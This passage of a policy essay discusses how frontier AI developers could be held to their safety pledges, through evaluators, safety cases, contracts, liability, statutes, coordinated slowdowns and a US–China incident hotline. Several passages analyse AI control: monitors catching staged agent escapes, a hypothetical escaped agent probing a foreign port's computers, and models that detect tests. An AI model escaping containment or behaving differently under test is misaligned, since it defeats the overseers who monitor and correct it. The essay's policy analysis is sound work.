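| Who may stop an activity | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI | The regulator, by a legal order |

Bank examiners can rarely tell the public what they find, but their agency can act on it, whereas METR can publish its findings but has to rely on others to act.

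A pilot review that ran from 21 July to 11 August gave OpenAI a 61-page report on weaknesses in how it monitors its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators, METR and Redwood, had not verified the company's fixes when they published their summary in October. They had examined the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with access find real problems, but weak evidence about how safe OpenAI's systems are now. A better agreement would have the evaluators test any claimed fix within, say, 30 days.

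METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier came from a project separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, which no outsider could have collected. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

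METR admits that Anthropic's redactions leave readers trusting its judgement more than they should. McCandlish replied that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions let the company decide how much of the case against it the public sees. A second evaluator could read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion.

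The report also raised the question of who decides whether a company has crossed one of its own thresholds. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Under the present policy, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

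Evaluators' independence also depends on who funds them and who chooses them. METR takes no funding from AI companies, and its donors include philanthropies and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1bn to developing safeguards together. Faculty may do honest work, but its parent has a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A levy on all frontier developers, paid to a body that assigns the evaluators,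 would deal with both problems. That body would still have to find qualified evaluators, and few groups have METR's experience.

Giving an evaluator a veto over training runs would also be risky, because a company that fears the veto will try to show the evaluator less. It might work better to let the evaluator require the board's safety committee to meet within 24 hours, with the run paused until the committee decides.

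### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

A safety case gives evaluators something definite to evaluate. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the practice comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Training runs usually continue unless someone shows that they are dangerous, but if a developer must have a valid safety case to keep training, the run stops unless someone can show that it is safe to go on.

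Suppose a company claims that it can continue a reinforcement-learning run for two more weeks without an agent reaching the internet unnoticed. It might argue that the isolated environment holds, that monitors catch any agent that gets out, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each claim needs a test. To test the monitors, staff could stage 300 escapes. If the monitors catch all 300, their true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a run with 50 real escapes would have a 39% chance of at least one going unnoticed. The company would then need better evidence that the environment holds, or a shorter run. The argument also goes out of date, because training changes the model.

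OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs on 29 September. It called them "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They include thresholds that block a run, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and alerts that pause a run automatically.

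A safety case can also become paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people, although its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe. The reviewer of a safety case should therefore be assigned to look for flaws in its argument, and should not report to anyone who needs the run to continue.

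### Contracts

A pledge on a developer's website has no counterparty who can sue if the developer breaks it, but a customer can sue if the same words are in its contract. A large customer could require the developer to follow the safety framework in force on the day they sign, give 60 days' notice before weakening it, and refund fees after a breach.

Customer contracts suit promises about security and data better than promises to hold a model back, because most customers want the new model sooner and would waive the clause. An evaluator has no such motive. METR's right to publish without approval is already a contract term, and a developer could use the same contract to promise not to release a model until the evaluator has finished testing it.

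### Liability for deceptive statements

US law already punishes some false claims about safety. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company did not intend to. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order governing its future conduct. The order made a voluntary promise enforceable, and in 2019, seven years later, Facebook paid $5bn for violating it.

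Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving intent. Regulators can also act on other public statements. In 2022 Boeing paid $200m, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes.

These laws work best on statements of fact. A company that says an independent auditor checks its controls, when no auditor does, could be liable whether or not the White House Accord binds it. A promise about the future is deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so a lawsuit over the broken pledge would probably fail. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's prospectus warns that decisions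 made for its mission may reduce the value of its shares. This warning protects Anthropic against investors who object to caution.

However, liability gives company lawyers a reason to make every promise vaguer. A law that requires certain promises and sets out what they must contain removes that option.

### A statute that holds a company to its own framework

California has partly turned promises into obligations by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a company can keep voluntary commitments in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to match Californian and EU law, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. California can probably enforce only the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers models that OpenAI has released and, only in some cases, those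 it uses internally.

Legislators could require every company's framework to name a result that stops a release, and require the company to give notice before weakening it. They could also stop companies from choosing who checks them. Amodei's outline of a law includes embedded evaluators and mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations that they license, according to WPXI. A licensed tester would still need customers, but it could lose its licence for testing them too leniently.

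### One pledge, rewritten

OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk shows what a rewording has to supply. A developer could replace it with a pledge like this, in which all the numbers are invented:

> Within seven days after a model finishes training, an outside evaluator will give it 20 hacking tasks that we have never seen. If the model solves 12 or more, or if the test is late, we will not release it or use it to train another model until the evaluator has sent 1,000 forbidden requests through our safeguards and the model has helped with no more than 10. Our board's safety committee chooses the evaluator, and an independent fund pays it. The evaluator will publish its results within five working days, without our approval. If we release the model early, we will refund everything customers pay for it until the evaluator's test is complete. We will announce any change to this rule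 90 days ahead, and no change will apply to a model already in training.

The trigger is a test score, and a late test counts as a failure, so the company gains nothing by stalling. The evaluator keeps the test tasks private because a model trained on them would score misleadingly well. The limit of 10 in 1,000 is demanding. At GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate, about 85 in 1,000 requests would get past the model, and the other safeguards would have to stop at least 75 of those.

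The refund has to be written into customers' contracts, or it is only another pledge. It removes the income from an early release, which is the main temptation, but it doesn't affect internal use, which earns no fees. To check internal use, the evaluator needs access to the logs of the company's computers and the right to announce a breach. Because some models can detect tests, the evaluator should also compare test results with what staff see in everyday use.

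A company that thinks 10 is too strict can write 30, provided it does so before anyone has tested the model.

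## How competitors and governments could slow together

A developer that makes strict commitments can still lose customers to a rival that has made none. Two companies may therefore both want a slower race, yet neither slows down.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a new model ready and must decide whether to delay its release for three months of safety work. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each company, in invented units.

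| | Birch holds | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 8 each | Alder 2, Birch 10 |
| Alder releases | Alder 10, Birch 2 | 4 each |

If Birch holds, Alder gets 8 by holding and 10 by releasing. If Birch releases, Alder gets 2 by holding and 4 by releasing. Whatever Birch does, Alder gets 2 more by releasing, and Birch faces the same choice. Both release and get 4, although each would have gotten 8 if both had held.

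If an inspector has a probability q of catching a company that releases early, and imposes a penalty F on each one caught, releasing early is worth an average of 10 − qF if the other company holds and 4 − qF if it does not. Holding is still worth 8 or 2, respectively, so it is at least as good as releasing in both cases once qF reaches 2. That requires a penalty of at least 8 if the inspector catches one early release in four, and at least 2.5 if the inspector catches four in five.

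Real companies face a less tidy choice, partly because holding back in public can attract customers, recruits or investors. If these are worth more than 2 to Alder, it should hold even when Birch releases. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, after an unsteady first week of trading, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell in the same session, after investors noticed Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So some investors were reacting to what Claude can do.

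Rivals also meet repeatedly. If Alder breaks an understanding, Birch can stop holding from then on, so Alder gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. Alder should keep its word if it thinks the chance of another round is always at least one in three. The threat works only if Birch notices the breach and can still respond. A developer whose model helps build the next one might get so far ahead in a single round that retaliation no longer matters.

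### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). Constantin (2026) counts 1,134 signatories in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts more than 1,300, presumably because people kept signing. The employees wanted the ability to slow down but did not set a date for doing so, which made the letter easy for their companies to endorse.

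OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that developers would agree among themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. The first is that developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds using a score called perplexity alongside other tests.

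Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-two chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. The table uses figures from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The third column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in the field.

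| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative" abilities, which he cannot predict |

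Pachocki likes the measure because it does not depend on testers guessing which abilities will appear next. He wants developers to agree not to pass a set level until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to the software that reads a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

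He also admits that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they were released almost three years apart, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of what OpenAI's models gained in those years. Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores can't be compared directly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's own figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them. An independent body could solve part of the problem by scoring every developer's model on the same secret texts. It would need to score them per character, because developers divide text into tokens differently.

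Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the example above, q and F would both be zero, and a company would still gain by releasing. OpenAI does publish its scores, which help its competitors but also make it easier for others to see where it stands.

Amodei, who had published his own essay a few hours earlier, would rely on legislation. His five principles for it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

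1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
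5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he suggests no values for the thresholds, which he would leave to an agency. He would also let states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

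Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes the principles but doubts Anthropic's commitment to them. He says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, according to Common Dreams (2026). That bill, an industry draft, would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock proposes that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so Congress can test this in 2027.

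The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing to China.

The group has also described four ways of slowing American developers:

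- Companies stop improving frontier models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies may use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- Companies keep the risk of catastrophe, as outside assessors judge it, below a ceiling such as 1% a month.

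Auditors struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger. The publication rule in the second option helps with this, because a company gains little by disguising capabilities research as safety research if its rivals can read the results. The ceiling in the fourth option is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 17 months would be 40%. AI Futures Project chose the 1% figure because it doubted that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China.

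The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Because the ban would apply to every American company, careful companies would not lose out to careless domestic competitors. But a court would have to decide when a model had surpassed human abilities, which is hard to judge because current models already beat most people at some kinds of intellectual work and fail at others.

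### Objections, and what supporters reply

An American law would bind only American developers. Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. One of those models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan. If Chinese developers took the lead during an American slowdown, the United States would have given up its advantage without making anyone safer.

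AI Futures Project replies that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres. AI Futures Project's argument depends on how much Chinese companies take from American ones, which a score on an index doesn't measure.

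Delay also makes people wait longer for the benefits of better models. If a superintelligent AI could prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day from the moment it arrived, about 10 million more people would die during a two-month delay. Real cures would reach patients more slowly than that. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in June that a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, so two more months would add about 2% to that time unless regulators sped up.

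Supporters have a better reply, that companies can slow the development of new models without withholding existing ones. Under the 70% rule, customers could use today's models more than they do now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, but they want any measure to leave the spread of existing AI alone or speed it up. The columnist in Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) would instead let developers push ahead in the laboratory but require stricter testing before release, as with new drugs. That would protect the public from a bad product but do nothing about risks inside the laboratory.

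Rules for frontier developers may benefit the companies that help write them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that companies with large legal teams would shut out new competitors, and that Amodei never explains who would keep the regulator honest. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt, although a company about to become a serious rival might not be.

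A numerical limit leaves officials less room for favouritism than a judgement about risk does. AI Futures Project says a limit on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. The waiting period Amodei proposes has the same advantage, but the power to block models that he also proposes does not. He asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

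President Trump rejected the call to slow down in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto of a bill. His administration has been willing to intervene, though. It forced Fable 5 off the market in June and had OpenAI limit its next launch. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, though that does not mean they would back any particular bill. Trump's stated concern is with winning, so a deal that also bound China would address that concern better than a purely American law.

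### What competition law lets rivals agree

If Alder and Birch both hold, both companies do well, but a competition authority would also see that their customers wait longer and have less choice. Laws against cartels are meant to stop rivals from arranging such outcomes between themselves. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

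In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat deals between rivals to fix prices or restrict output as automatically illegal, even when the intentions are good, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court answered that such arguments should be made to Congress.

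European law also prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement.

| What AI developers might do together | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a security flaw or an escaped agent | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and release plans |
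| Write a safety test that any developer can use | Usually lawful, if it rests on technical merit and does not shut out competitors |
| Ask Congress for a waiting period | Lawful, even if the law would hurt other companies |
| Promise one another not to release a model until it passes a common test | Uncertain, because a court would weigh the safety benefit against the lost competition |
| Agree on a date before which nobody releases, or a cap on how capable models may be | Probably illegal without government approval |

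OpenAI's shared limits come close to the last row. Amodei's law would avoid this problem because companies would be obeying a statute, not an agreement with rivals. Without a law, a company can still adopt a rule on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, and others may copy it. But a chief executive who publicly offers to pause if rivals do too may be investigated, since regulators can treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

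A government that wants to permit more cooperation between competitors has three options. The first is a letter from the Justice Department saying that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement. Companies can already ask for one, but the letter does not stop a customer or a state from suing, and a customer who wins can collect three times its damages.

The second is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to slow down would qualify.

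The third option is a new statute, which could either require companies to wait or exempt a specific agreement between them from antitrust law. An exemption would be safer if it covered only safety tests and waiting periods, excluded prices and wages, required a government official at every meeting, and expired after two years. European law would still apply to companies that sell in Europe.

### What the US–China channel can carry

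In September 2026, during a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI.

If an American company's agent escaped and started probing the computers of a Chinese port, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. American officials could use the hotline to explain that it was an accident, how to recognise the agent's traffic and who was trying to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

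The channel can work only as fast as companies report to their own governments. The California and New York laws allow them at least 24 hours. An escaped agent could do its damage well before then, so the United States would need a federal rule requiring reports within an hour or two. The other government also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

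A hotline can't verify a slowdown, because a claim that a company has stopped training still has to be checked. The talks might eventually help with verification. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use them to prepare verification methods and to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability.

China has reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's September proposal. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei does pair cooperation with chip controls meant to keep the United States ahead. Fist and colleagues argue that a longer lead gives American negotiators more leverage. But it also gives China less reason to accept a freeze, which would keep it in second place.

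### Where the sides really differ

The size of the American lead over China limits how long a purely domestic law can delay developers without giving up that lead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians with wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement to an AI system. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a twelve-month one. If Chinese developers depend on American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink less. Officials could estimate the lead better by timing how long Chinese models take to match each American release on tests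 that no developer has seen.

Whether anyone can verify a pause depends on what the pause forbids. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count chips and check how companies use them. A breach of a waiting period is harder to see from outside, because the same chips in the same building are doing a different job. But a company would have to break the waiting period often to gain much. An inspector who examines one job in ten has a 10% chance of catching a single forbidden job, and an 88% chance of catching a company that runs 20. In the example of Alder and Birch, that higher chance of detection would reduce the penalty needed to deter a breach from 20 to about 2.3. Embedded evaluators could do such checks in American companies now. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors read its companies' records.

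The sides also disagree about how much a short delay would improve safety. Amodei wants to gain a year or two for alignment work, but in the AI Futures Project's model, his proposed waiting period would gain a few months. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group wants a longer pause, and its results depend on how much it assumes AI speeds up research. Even so, Amodei's plan would gain a year or two only if the agency lengthened the wait considerably or blocked some models.

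Weeks are enough for some kinds of work. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI found and closed several routes to the internet. But Lifland is worried about how to be confident that a system more capable than its makers will do what they intend, and he doesn't think researchers are a year or two from solving that problem. A legislator who must choose between 60 days and nine months could ask each developer which tests it would run in the first 60 days and which results would lead it to ask for more time.
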